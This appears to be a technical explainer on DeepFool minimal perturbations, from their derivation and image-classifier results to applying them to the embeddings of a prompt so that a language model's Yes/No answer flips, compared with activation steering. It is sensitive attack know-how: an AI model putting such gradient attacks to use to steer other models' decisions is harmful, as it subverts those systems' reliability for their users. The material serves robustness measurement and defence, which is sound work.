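# DeepFool-style minimal perturbations of prompts and the steering of language-model decisions

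## Language-model decisions as margins between answers

The DeepFool algorithm looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier change its answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) built it for image classifiers, where the input is a grid of pixel values and the change is a faint pattern laid over the picture. A language model that has to answer Yes or No is also a classifier of a kind, and it too converts its input, the prompt, into a list of numbers before doing any other computation. One can therefore also look for the smallest change to a prompt that turns a Yes into a No.

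Activation steering leaves the prompt unchanged and changes numbers inside the model while it runs. The two approaches come from different research communities, but on a Yes-or-No question both change the same quantity, so they can be compared. No published study seems to have run DeepFool on the prompts of a modern chat model. The case for doing so draws on experiments with text classifiers, related gradient-based attacks and steering research, so much of it is argument by analogy.

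### From a prompt to two scores

A prompt might contain a one-line film review, "The plot is thin, but the acting kept me watching," followed by the question "Is this review positive? Answer Yes or No."

The model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector, in a table. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives typical sizes for a small model: a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and about 768 numbers per embedding. At that size, a 30-token prompt becomes 30 × 768 = 23,040 numbers. Only about 50,000 points in the 768-dimensional space correspond to tokens. The model can also compute with the points between them, but those points don't represent any text.

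The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions to a running vector. An attention block adds information from earlier positions in the text, and then a feed-forward block processes each position separately and adds the result. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. By the last layer, the activation at the final position can contain the needed information from both the review and the question.

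The model multiplies that last activation by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

### The margin and the decision boundary

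For the review question only two of the 50,000 logits matter much. Their difference is the margin:

f = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

The decision is Yes when f is positive and No when f is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs, or of internal states, where f is zero. If the model initially answers No, it is convenient to swap the two terms of f, so that the margin is always the current answer's term minus its rival's and changing the decision always means lowering f below zero.

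If the logits are 14.2 for Yes and 12.7 for No, the margin is 1.5. Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, which cancels in their ratio, so Yes is e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as probable as No regardless of the other tokens' logits. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes that the margin is therefore also the difference between the two log-probabilities, and describes it geometrically. Each token has its own column in the unembedding matrix, and the margin f measures how far the final activation extends along one fixed direction, the Yes column minus the No column. The boundary is therefore flat at the end of the model, setting aside a normalisation step that many models apply just before the unembedding. In the space of the 23,040 embedding numbers, with all the layers in between, the same boundary is a curved surface with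 no known closed form.

Margins are measured in logits because probabilities, though easier to read, barely change when a model is confident. If Yes and No are the only possible answers, a drop in the margin from 6 to 4 lowers the probability of Yes from 99.8% to 98.2%, while a drop of the same size from 1 to −1 lowers it from 73% to 27%. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a paper on moral judgments in language models, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59 percent of the benchmark examples, so shifts that were clear in logits were barely visible in probabilities.

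A model can express its answer in several ways, so *Rule vs. Consequence* adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", does the same for the four negative forms, and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. A model can also begin its reply with a word from neither group. If "The" has the highest logit, f still has a sign, but we can no longer tell from the sign what the user will see.

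Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, fix both the answer token and its rival before they change anything in the model, because a rival that could switch partway through would put extra kinks in the function. Their score is a contrast between two next-token logits, and they do not claim that it measures whether the answer is correct or what the model would go on to write. The same limit applies to every margin discussed here.

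### Gradient, distance and access

Pushing the margin towards zero efficiently requires knowing which of the 23,040 numbers to change. The slope for each number is the rate at which f moves when that number changes slightly, and the gradient is the list of all 23,040 slopes. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train networks, computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the model. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common use of the gradient, which is to take the part that belongs to one token and treat its length as a measure of the model's sensitivity to that token. In the example, "thin" and "kept" would probably score higher than "the", though this is an untested guess.

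A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point, and in some current models it can miss changes in the margin even there. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model holds many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When a slight change in the router's scores swaps one expert for another, the margin can jump, and this jump can't be predicted from the slope on either side. Xu and colleagues tested this effect in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, both of which select eight experts per layer. They replaced experts at up to three layers and used derivatives to predict the resulting change in the margin. On Qwen, the average error was 0.055 logits when later layers were free to switch experts, and 0.00025 when the researchers held those choices fixed. Taking twenty derivative samples along the path of the change instead of five barely reduced the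 error. The researchers changed experts rather than prompts, so this is only evidence by analogy for prompt changes, but a changed prompt also alters the routers' inputs and could cause the same switches.

Which change is smallest depends on how we measure size. The usual choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which extends ordinary straight-line distance to many dimensions. The main alternative is the max norm, which is the size of the largest single change. The two can differ greatly. If all 23,040 numbers change by 0.01, the max norm is 0.01 and the Euclidean norm is about 1.5.

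Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. Anyone can get this access if the model's weights are public. A user who can reach a model only through a chat window lacks it, and also cannot enter altered embeddings because the window accepts only text.

### How much damage, or how small a change

One kind of gradient-based attack, the fixed-budget attack, limits the size of the change and tries to do as much harm as possible within that limit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input number by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the model's training loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) a standard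 test. PGD takes many small steps of this kind and after each one pulls the result back inside the permitted range. Both attacks work on the loss and not directly on the margin f, but when there are only two possible answers and Yes is correct, the usual loss is log(1 + e^−f), which rises exactly when f falls.

The smallest change that alters the answer is called a minimal perturbation, and DeepFool is a method for estimating it.

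A toy model with two input numbers shows the difference between a fixed-budget attack and a minimal perturbation. Its margin f is 2, and f rises by 3 for each unit of the first number and by 4 for each unit of the second. An attacker who may move each number by at most 0.1 lowers both and reduces the margin by 0.7, which leaves the answer unchanged. With a budget of 0.3, the margin falls by 2.1 and the answer flips. Under the Euclidean norm, the minimal perturbation follows the steepest slope, where the margin falls by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance, and reaches the boundary after 2/5 = 0.4 units. Under the max norm, the minimal perturbation is 2/7, or about 0.29. Neither figure is more correct, so a distance is not much use unless its norm is given.

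Raising the budget of a fixed-budget attack until the answer changes turns it into a search for the minimal perturbation. At a single budget, the attack either succeeds or fails, and a failure may only mean that the attack was weak. The search gives a number for each input, which is the size of the smallest change it found that flips the answer. This number is an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary, because the search may have missed a nearer crossing.

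The literature also differs on what counts as a flip. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines the minimal perturbation as the smallest one that makes the model depart from the true label, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it as the smallest one that changes the model's own earlier answer. The second definition is more useful for language models because so many cases are matters of judgment. People may not agree on whether a lukewarm film review is positive, but the distance to the model's decision boundary still exists.

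### Words, embeddings and activations

A change can be made to the words of the prompt, to their embeddings, or to the model's activations. Changing words, for instance replacing "thin" with "slight", is the only option open to an ordinary user, and these changes are discrete. Embeddings vary continuously, so gradients apply directly, but a shifted embedding will usually match no token in the vocabulary. Activations also vary continuously, and a changed activation need not correspond to any prompt.

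*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer list of places to intervene, including the model's weights and the procedure that selects each token. Changing the weights produces a different model, so it reveals little about where the original model's boundary lies. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) changes the scores themselves, adding a constant to the logits of chosen tokens to control style. On a Yes-or-No question, this would impose the answer directly, since adding 2 to the logit of No reduces the margin by exactly 2.

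Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, write this as h + αv, where h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is the dose, the multiplier that sets the vector's strength. Usually the same vector is used for many prompts, whereas DeepFool computes a new perturbation for each input. Some authors also use "steering" for prompting, but here, as in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), it refers only to adding vectors inside the model.

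### Attack, measurement and control

Computing how to move a margin is useful for both attacking a model and defending it. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why attacks are so easy in high dimensions. In a linear model with n weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε can change the output by ε × m × n, so thousands of changes too small to notice add up to a large one. The same step can be used in training as a defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image network on its own FGSM examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues combined attack and defence in a single formula, in which an inner search finds the worst permitted change and an outer search adjusts the weights to withstand it. Their network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for small colour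 photographs kept 46%. These results are all for images, where a tiny change to the input is easy to make and hard to see.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure a classifier's robustness at a given input by the length of the minimal perturbation, and they warn that a crude estimate of this length can lead to wrong conclusions about which classifier is more robust. In the review question, a short distance would mean that a slight shift in the embeddings could overturn a Yes. The margin f alone does not reveal this, because the distance also depends on how steeply f falls toward zero.

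Most steering research aims to control what models write. Turner and colleagues built a vector from the contrast between the prompts "Love" and "Hate", and in a separate test they steered models to continue IMDb film reviews with the opposite sentiment. They scored the continuations with a separate sentiment classifier. The sentiment of a continuation is a broader target than the margin between two tokens, so their result is indirect evidence about decision boundaries.

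## How DeepFool finds the nearest decision boundary

The shortest path from a point to a flat surface meets the surface at a right angle. DeepFool applies this fact to decision boundaries. Most of them are curved, so the algorithm approximates the boundary as flat, moves to that flat surface by the shortest path, and repeats the calculation from the new point.

### The step for a flat boundary

Suppose the margin is a linear function of the input, f(x) = g·x + b, where g·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The gradient is then g everywhere and the boundary f = 0 is flat. Adding a change r to the input changes the margin by g·r, so r lands on the boundary exactly when

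g·r = −f(x)

Many changes satisfy this equation, and DeepFool needs the shortest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of g·r is at most ‖g‖ × ‖r‖, where ‖ ‖ stands for the Euclidean norm, and it reaches that limit only when r points along g or directly against it. Any change that reaches the boundary is therefore at least |f| / ‖g‖ long, and the one change of exactly that length is a multiple of g. Putting r = c × g into the equation gives c = −f / ‖g‖², and so

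r = −f(x) g / ‖g‖², with length |f(x)| / ‖g‖

In the earlier toy model, with a margin of 2 and slopes of 3 and 4, the step is −2 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.24, −0.32), which has the same length of 0.4 found before. The formula works for either answer because the minus sign makes the step go downhill when f is positive and uphill when f is negative. An input with a larger margin can be closer to the boundary if its gradient is also larger. For example, an input with a margin of 6 and a gradient of length 30 is 0.2 from the boundary, while one with a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2 is 0.5 away.

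### The loop for a curved boundary

In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point. DeepFool handles this by linearisation, which means replacing f near the current point by the flat function with the same value and gradient. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for two answers is short:

1. Compute the margin f and its gradient g at the current input.
2. Move the input by −f g / ‖g‖².
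3. If the answer is unchanged, go back to step 1.
4. Once the answer has changed, add up all the moves and multiply the total by 1 + η.

DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1 + η because the moves often approach the boundary without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set η to 0.02, which makes the perturbation 2% longer, and *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses the same value.

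Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the loop is a form of Newton's method, the standard way to find where a function equals zero, applied to one equation with many unknowns. Newton's method usually needs few steps, but the zero it finds may not be the nearest. Each DeepFool move is the shortest from the current point to the current flat approximation, but the loop doesn't check whether the moves add up to the shortest route from the original input. The inventors call the procedure greedy and do not claim that it finds the optimum.

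*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) proves that DeepFool's moves converge to a boundary point if the boundary is close enough, the gradient does not become too small near the input, and the gradient changes smoothly and not too fast. The mixture-of-experts models described earlier break the smoothness condition wherever a router switches experts.

Logits are a safer choice than probabilities for running the algorithm. Both give the same boundary, but probabilities flatten out when a model is confident, which makes the first step longer. With only two possible answers, the difference between their probabilities is tanh(f/2), and linearising it gives a first step of length sinh(|f|) / ‖g‖, compared with |f| / ‖g‖ for logits. The step is about 1.4 times as long at a margin of 1.5 and about 34 times as long at a margin of 6, where it would probably land far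 beyond the region in which the linearisation is accurate.

### Several answers and other norms

When there are more than two possible answers, each alternative to the current answer has its own decision boundary. Let f_k be the current answer's logit minus the logit of alternative k, and let w_k be the gradient of f_k. DeepFool computes |f_k| / ‖w_k‖ for every alternative, picks the one with the smallest value, and takes the step −f_k w_k / ‖w_k‖² towards its boundary.

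The nearest rival answer is not always the one with the second-highest logit. Suppose a model can call a review Positive, Negative or Mixed, and currently says Positive. If its margin over Mixed is 1.5 with a gradient of length 3, the estimated distance to Mixed is 0.5. If its margin over Negative is 2 with a gradient of length 8, the estimated distance to Negative is 0.25. DeepFool therefore moves toward Negative, although Mixed has the higher logit. It repeats the comparison at every step, so the target can change, and it stops as soon as any other answer wins. A Yes-or-No question has only one rival, but each additional answer requires another gradient at every step, which takes more computation.

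The method also works for other norms. The p-norm raises the absolute changes to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root, so p = 2 is the Euclidean norm. For a general p, the distance to a flat boundary is |f| / ‖g‖_q, where q = p / (p − 1), and input number i moves by

r_i = −f × sign(g_i) × |g_i|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^q

For the max norm, q is 1, so every input number moves by the same amount, which is |f| divided by the sum of the absolute slopes, or 2/7 in the toy model. FGSM moves in the same direction when there are two answers and the model's current answer is correct.

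### The original results on images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the algorithm on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and large photographs (ImageNet). For each image, they divided the length of the perturbation by the length of the image's vector of pixel values, then averaged these ratios over the images. They compared DeepFool with FGSM and with an older method that solves a series of optimisation problems for each image.

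| Network and data | DeepFool | FGSM | Older optimisation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% | 39% | 12% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 2.4% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% | 3.9% |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | not tested |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | not tested |

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool changed the label with a perturbation about 500 times smaller than the image. It usually needed fewer than three steps. On the Network in Network model, it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.18 seconds for FGSM and more than 50 seconds for the optimisation method.

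The comparison with FGSM somewhat overstates DeepFool's advantage. FGSM has no stopping rule, so the researchers chose the smallest perturbation size that fooled the network on 90% of the images and used it for all of them, including images that needed much less. The table also gives both attacks' perturbations in the Euclidean norm, although FGSM spreads its change evenly over all pixels, which suits the max norm. When the researchers repeated the comparison in the max norm on the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with three and a half to five times in the Euclidean norm.

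They also trained the four smaller networks for five more rounds on perturbed images. Training on DeepFool's images raised the robustness of the MNIST networks by 50% and that of Network in Network by about 40%. Training on FGSM's images sometimes lowered robustness. It also raised Network in Network's error rate on ordinary test images from 11.5% to 21.2%, compared with 11.2% after training on DeepFool's images. They attribute this to oversized perturbations, which can turn one digit into another, so that the network learns from wrongly labelled examples. Consistent with this, training was less effective when they doubled or tripled the length of DeepFool's perturbations. They also used DeepFool to measure robustness, so the reported gains depend on its accuracy.

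### A worked example

A function of two numbers shows how accurate the algorithm is. Take

f = x₁² + x₂ − 3

and start at the point (1, 0). The margin is −2, so the current answer is No, and the boundary is the curve x₂ = 3 − x₁². The gradient is (2x₁, 1), which at the starting point is (2, 1), with a squared length of 5. The first step is therefore

r = 2 × (2, 1) / 5 = (0.8, 0.4)

with length 2/√5 ≈ 0.894. It leads to (1.8, 0.4), where f = 3.24 + 0.4 − 3 = 0.64. The margin is now positive, so the answer has changed and the loop stops after a single step. The final factor of 1.02 lengthens the perturbation to 0.912, although here it has already crossed.

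The step is too long because the flat approximation does not account for f rising faster as x₁ grows. To shorten the perturbation without changing its direction, we find the fraction t of the step at which f is zero. This gives 0.64t² + 2t − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is t ≈ 0.797. The shortened perturbation ends at about (1.637, 0.319) and has length 0.713.

Even this is not the minimum. The distance from (1, 0) to a point on the curve is smallest where 2x₁³ − 5x₁ − 1 = 0, so the nearest boundary point is about (1.673, 0.201), at a distance of 0.702. DeepFool's original step was 27% longer than necessary. Most of the excess came from going too far, and the remaining 1.5% from a slightly wrong direction.

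Starting from the other side of the curve gives a different kind of error. At (2, 0) the margin is 1 and the gradient is (4, 1), so the first step has length 1/√17 ≈ 0.243 and reduces the margin to 0.055. The next step reduces it to 0.0002, and later steps bring it closer to zero without making it negative. The loop as written would never end, so a program has to check the answer after applying the factor 1 + η, which pushes the point across the curve. The perturbation before that factor is about 0.2577 long, and the true distance is 0.2576.

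The first step from (2, 0) is shorter than the true distance to the boundary, so |f| / ‖g‖, calculated once at the original input, is only an estimate and can be too low or too high. A perturbation that has changed the answer must be at least as long as the distance to the nearest boundary, so the length of DeepFool's output is an upper bound on that distance. Without further information, we can't know how loose the bound is.

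In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to estimate the distance from images to the decision boundary, because calculating the exact distance for a deep network is intractable. When the algorithm failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded. The average estimated distance fell during ordinary training, even while test error was still falling. Because the estimate is an upper bound, its fall is good evidence that the true distance also fell if the bound stayed about equally loose throughout, which DeepFool alone can't establish.

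### Two conditions for a minimal perturbation

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues start from two conditions that every minimal perturbation must satisfy when the boundary is smooth. It must end on the boundary, because otherwise a shorter perturbation would also change the answer. It must also meet the boundary at a right angle, and so run parallel to the gradient there, because otherwise moving its end point slightly along the boundary would shorten it.

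In the worked example, DeepFool's step fails the first condition because it ends at f = 0.64. The shortened step ends on the boundary but fails the second condition because it meets the boundary about 10 degrees from a right angle. The true minimum meets both conditions, but so does a point on the far side of the curve at about (−1.47, 0.84), which is 2.61 from the start. The conditions can therefore rule out a candidate but can't prove that it is the nearest crossing.

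To check the first condition on real networks, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shrank DeepFool's perturbations for a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations had been minimal, the slightest shrinking should have restored the original labels. But the share of fooled images dropped sharply only when the perturbations were about 90% of their original length. To check the second condition, they measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end. The cosine is 1 when the two are parallel. It was 0.89 for the small LeNet network but 0.14 for ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees.

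Their SuperDeepFool algorithm adds a second kind of step that corrects the direction. If x₀ is the original input, x the current point and g the gradient at x, the new step replaces x by

x₀ + [(x − x₀)·g / ‖g‖²] g

This is the projection of the perturbation onto the gradient, which keeps the part that runs along the gradient and removes the part perpendicular to it. The projection never lengthens the perturbation, but it can move the point back across the boundary, in which case the algorithm returns to DeepFool steps. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of alternating DeepFool steps with projections and got the best results by running DeepFool until the label changes and then projecting once.

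In the worked example, DeepFool stops at (1.8, 0.4), where the gradient is (3.6, 1). Projecting the perturbation (0.8, 0.4) onto this gradient gives about (0.846, 0.235), with length 0.878. This new perturbation is only slightly shorter than DeepFool's and still changes the answer, so the algorithm stops. Its direction, however, is almost right. Shortening it until it just touches the boundary gives a length of 0.7025, against a true minimum of 0.7024. This shortening is a separate operation, a line search, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues add at the end.

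On real networks, DeepFool's error came more from the direction of its perturbations than from their length. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, a line search cut the average DeepFool perturbation from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without a line search and 0.09 with one. On an ImageNet network, SuperDeepFool lowered the median perturbation from 0.31 to 0.09 but raised the average number of gradient computations from 23 to 37. On a version of that network trained to resist attacks, the median fell from 1.36 to 0.80. The cosine for ResNet-18 rose from 0.14 to 0.72, which is still an angle of about 44 degrees, so even these perturbations are probably not minimal. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, an attack called ALMA found a smaller median perturbation than SuperDeepFool (1.26 compared with 1.37), but it needed 1,000 gradient computations per image instead of 52.

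DeepFool's error also varies between networks, which distorts comparisons more than a constant error would. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image. DeepFool's median distance was 0.40 without max-pooling and 0.90 with it, which suggests that max-pooling more than doubles robustness. SuperDeepFool's medians were 0.16 and 0.21, so max-pooling still appears to help, but DeepFool greatly exaggerated the effect. The original DeepFool paper had criticized FGSM for much the same problem.

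### DeepFool among later attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), an independent comparison of 102 implementations of attacks on image networks, ranks DeepFool near the bottom. Each implementation was allowed up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its score reflects how close it came to the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image, and matching that minimum every time would score 100%. On CIFAR-10 in the Euclidean norm, two DeepFool implementations scored 40.6% and 32.3%, while the best attack, DDN, scored 92.9%. The better DeepFool implementation was about 13 times faster than DDN because it stops at the first boundary crossing.

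In this test DeepFool hardly beat the single-step gradient attacks it had clearly outperformed in 2015. The Euclidean version of the fast gradient method scored 37.9%, and in the max norm FGSM scored 62.9% against 46.8% for DeepFool. One likely reason is that Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest successful budget for each image, whereas the original experiment used one budget for all images. DeepFool does no such search after it crosses the boundary.

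Researchers who want the tightest estimate now combine several attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each input. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, do this with seven minimum-norm attacks, and DeepFool is not among them. They note that each attack returns only an upper bound, so adding attacks can lower the estimate but can't show that it has reached the true distance. One of the seven, which they adapted from a fixed-budget method, does use DeepFool's central idea. It sets its starting radius with a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much like |f| / ‖g‖.

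The reasons to use DeepFool on a language model are that it is simple and takes little compute, and a line search or a projection step can remove part of its error. Extensions include universal perturbations, which combine steps from many inputs into one vector, and text versions, which have to end in real words. All the measurements above come from images. The tested model closest to a language model is a vision transformer, an image classifier built from the same kind of attention and feed-forward blocks. On it, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found a median perturbation size of 0.29 with DeepFool and 0.10 with SuperDeepFool. They suggest that minimal perturbations could also probe the geometry of a language model's embedding space, but they did not try it.

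## Applying the DeepFool step to the embeddings of a prompt

DeepFool needs a margin, the gradient of that margin, and an input that can change continuously. A prompt meets all three conditions once the model has looked up its embeddings. The step is the same as for images, but applying it to a prompt requires several choices that do not arise with images, and these choices affect the distance it finds.

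### The algorithm for a prompt

Let e₁ to eₙ be the embeddings of the prompt's n tokens, and let g_i be the part of the gradient that belongs to token i. In a model with 768 numbers per embedding, g_i is a list of 768 slopes. The algorithm is:

1. Choose the two answers and the tokens that may change.
2. Run the model on the current embeddings and compute the margin f.
3. Run one backward pass to get g_i for every token that may change.
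4. Add up the squared lengths of these gradients to get G, and move each of the tokens by r_i = −f g_i / G.
5. Multiply the total change so far by 1.02 and run the model on the result. Stop if the rival answer now wins. Otherwise go back to step 2 without the extra 2%.

Step 4 treats all the changeable embeddings as one long vector and projects it onto the flat approximation to the boundary, moving it to the nearest point. The predicted distance is |f| / √G. Each token's embedding moves along its own gradient, and embeddings with longer gradients move further.

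*Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025), which uses DeepFool to test classifiers, states that the method usually takes fewer than ten iterations. Nobody seems to have published a count for prompts, so a program should also limit the number of iterations.

The algorithm changes the copies of the embeddings that the model has looked up and leaves the embedding table unchanged. If "the" occurs three times in a prompt, its three copies can move in different directions.

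Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, so rounding can erase a smaller change. DeepFool's perturbations for large photographs were only about 0.2% to 0.3% of the image's norm. Doing the computation in 32 bits is safer.

DeepFool does not use the correct answer at any step. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that if a model's prediction is already wrong, pushing the input across the nearest boundary might correct it.

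### Which tokens may change

Besides the review, a chat prompt contains the question, the instruction to answer Yes or No, and formatting markers that show where each turn begins. If all of these can change, DeepFool may alter the instruction instead of the model's judgment of the review. For example, shifting the embedding of "Yes" in "Answer Yes or No" could make the model less likely to answer Yes regardless of the review.

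The last token of the prompt is a special case because the model predicts its answer from that position. Each layer adds to the running vector, so part of any shift in the last embedding carries through to the final activation. DeepFool could therefore raise the logit of No by shifting this embedding, without affecting how the model processes the review. To measure how firmly the review supports a Yes, it makes sense to change only the embeddings of the review's tokens.

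Freezing tokens removes their terms from G, so the predicted distance stays the same or grows. The true minimum distance can't shrink either, because freezing tokens only rules out changes that were allowed before. Two distances are therefore comparable only if the same kinds of tokens could change in both.

Prompt length also affects the distance. If k tokens all have gradients of the same length, G is proportional to k and the distance falls as 1/√k. A review with four times as many such tokens would appear half as far from the boundary. Multiplying the distance by √k removes this effect. Real gradients probably don't stay the same size as a review gets longer, so the correction is only approximate.

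### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose the model answers Yes with a margin of 1.2, and only the tokens "plot" and "thin" may change. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding has two numbers. The gradient is (0.3, 0.4) at "plot" and (0, 1.2) at "thin", so the lengths are 0.5 and 1.2, and their squares sum to G = 0.25 + 1.44 = 1.69.

The predicted distance is 1.2 / √1.69 = 1.2 / 1.3 ≈ 0.923. "Plot" moves by −1.2 × (0.3, 0.4) / 1.69 ≈ (−0.213, −0.284), and "thin" moves by about (0, −0.852). Moving "thin" lowers the margin by 1.02, and moving "plot" lowers it by the remaining 0.18.

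The distance is 1.2 / 1.2 = 1.0 if only "thin" may change and 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4 if only "plot" may change. Letting "plot" change as well as "thin" therefore shortens the perturbation by less than 8%, while freezing "thin" makes it 2.6 times as long as when both may change.

These figures use the Euclidean length of the whole change. Other measures of size give different minima for the same margin and gradients:

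| Measure of size | Smallest change | Tokens that move |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the whole change | 0.923 | both, "thin" further |
| Sum of the lengths of the tokens' changes | 1.0 | only "thin" |
| Length of the longest change to any token | 0.706 | both, equally far |
| Largest change to any single number | 0.632 | both |

Minimizing the sum of lengths puts the whole change on the token with the longest gradient. This suits methods that then replace a few words, since every embedding that has moved must be turned back into a real token. Minimizing the longest change spreads the perturbation over the whole prompt, which helps keep every token close to its original meaning.

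### Scaling by the length of the embeddings

A distance of 0.923 means little unless we know how long the embeddings are. For images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the length of the perturbation by the length of the image vector. For a prompt, we can divide it by the length of the whole embedding vector or by the typical length of a token's embedding.

*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt as a single embedding vector. The paper plots vector lengths from about 40 to 120 across four models. A change of length 1 would be 2.5% of the shortest vector and 0.8% of the longest, so raw distances from different models are hard to compare.

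Dividing every token's change by the same typical length alters only the units. Dividing each token's change by the length of its own embedding also alters the direction of the smallest perturbation. If s_i is the length of token i's embedding, the relative distance is

|f| / √(sum of s_i² ‖g_i‖²)

and the step becomes r_i = −f s_i² g_i / (sum of s_j² ‖g_j‖²). Suppose the embedding of "plot" has length 4 and that of "thin" has length 1. Changing only "plot" now costs 1.2 / (4 × 0.5) = 0.6, changing only "thin" costs 1.0, and changing both costs about 0.51. "Plot" has become the cheaper token to change, although the model and the prompt are the same.

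### Tens of thousands of rival tokens

The pseudo-code for DeepFool in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* loops over every class except the current one. An image classifier might have ten or a thousand classes, but a language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and a tenth of a second per gradient, a single step would take well over an hour.

Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, faced this problem with TrOCR, a model that turns a picture of a handwritten line into text, generating it token by token as a language model does. They adapted DeepFool to check only the competing tokens with the highest logits. The nearest boundary was "almost always" that of the token with the second-highest logit, so in their tests they checked only that token and took only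 one step. They don't say how often another token's boundary was nearer.

This result suggests that a short list of rivals would usually be enough for a chat model as well. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from an experiment that changed pixels and used a small model with 62 million parameters. A chat model's runner-up may also be another spelling of the same answer. If the model outputs "Yes" and the runner-up is "yes", crossing the nearest boundary would not change the model's answer about the review. Fixing "Yes" and "No" as the two answers avoids this problem, as does adding up the probabilities of each answer's spellings before computing the margin.

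Even when the pair of answer tokens is fixed, a third token such as "The" may have the highest logit, so the check in step 5 should cover the whole vocabulary and record any case in which neither answer ranks first.

### Answers several tokens long

If the possible answers are "mostly positive" and "mostly negative", they share their first token, so the margin can be computed at the second token, with "mostly" added to the prompt. Longer answers may differ at many tokens, and then a single pair of logits is not enough to determine the decision.

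Tang, Pitis and McIlraith use a margin that works for whole answers. To repair prompts so that a model follows a policy, they compare a reference answer that follows the policy with one that violates it. They average the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, and the margin is the difference between the two averages. They use it to score edits to the prompt's text, but it also has a gradient at every embedding, so DeepFool could use it without any other change.

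Dividing by length moves the boundary, however. Suppose a two-token answer has a total log-probability of −1.0 and a four-token answer has −1.6. The short answer is more probable, at 37% against 20%, but its average per token is lower, at −0.5 against −0.4, so the long answer wins under the normalised margin. Dividing by length prevents long answers from losing merely because they are long, but a zero margin no longer means the two answers are equally probable.

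DeepFool can also target several output tokens at once. Beerens and Higham computed a separate step for every output token, then added the sum of the steps to the image. They tested this on 1,861 lines of handwriting by 128 writers and compared it with FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared norm and a penalty for leaving the output unchanged. They rescaled all the perturbations to the same sizes, up to about 1% of the image's norm, and found that DeepFool caused the fewest wrong characters at every size.

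They suggest that DeepFool's step, which aims only for the runner-up's boundary, may be too small to change several tokens. The test also measured how much damage a perturbation of a given size does, whereas DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. And because they ran only one step, the algorithm could not correct errors in its flat approximation.

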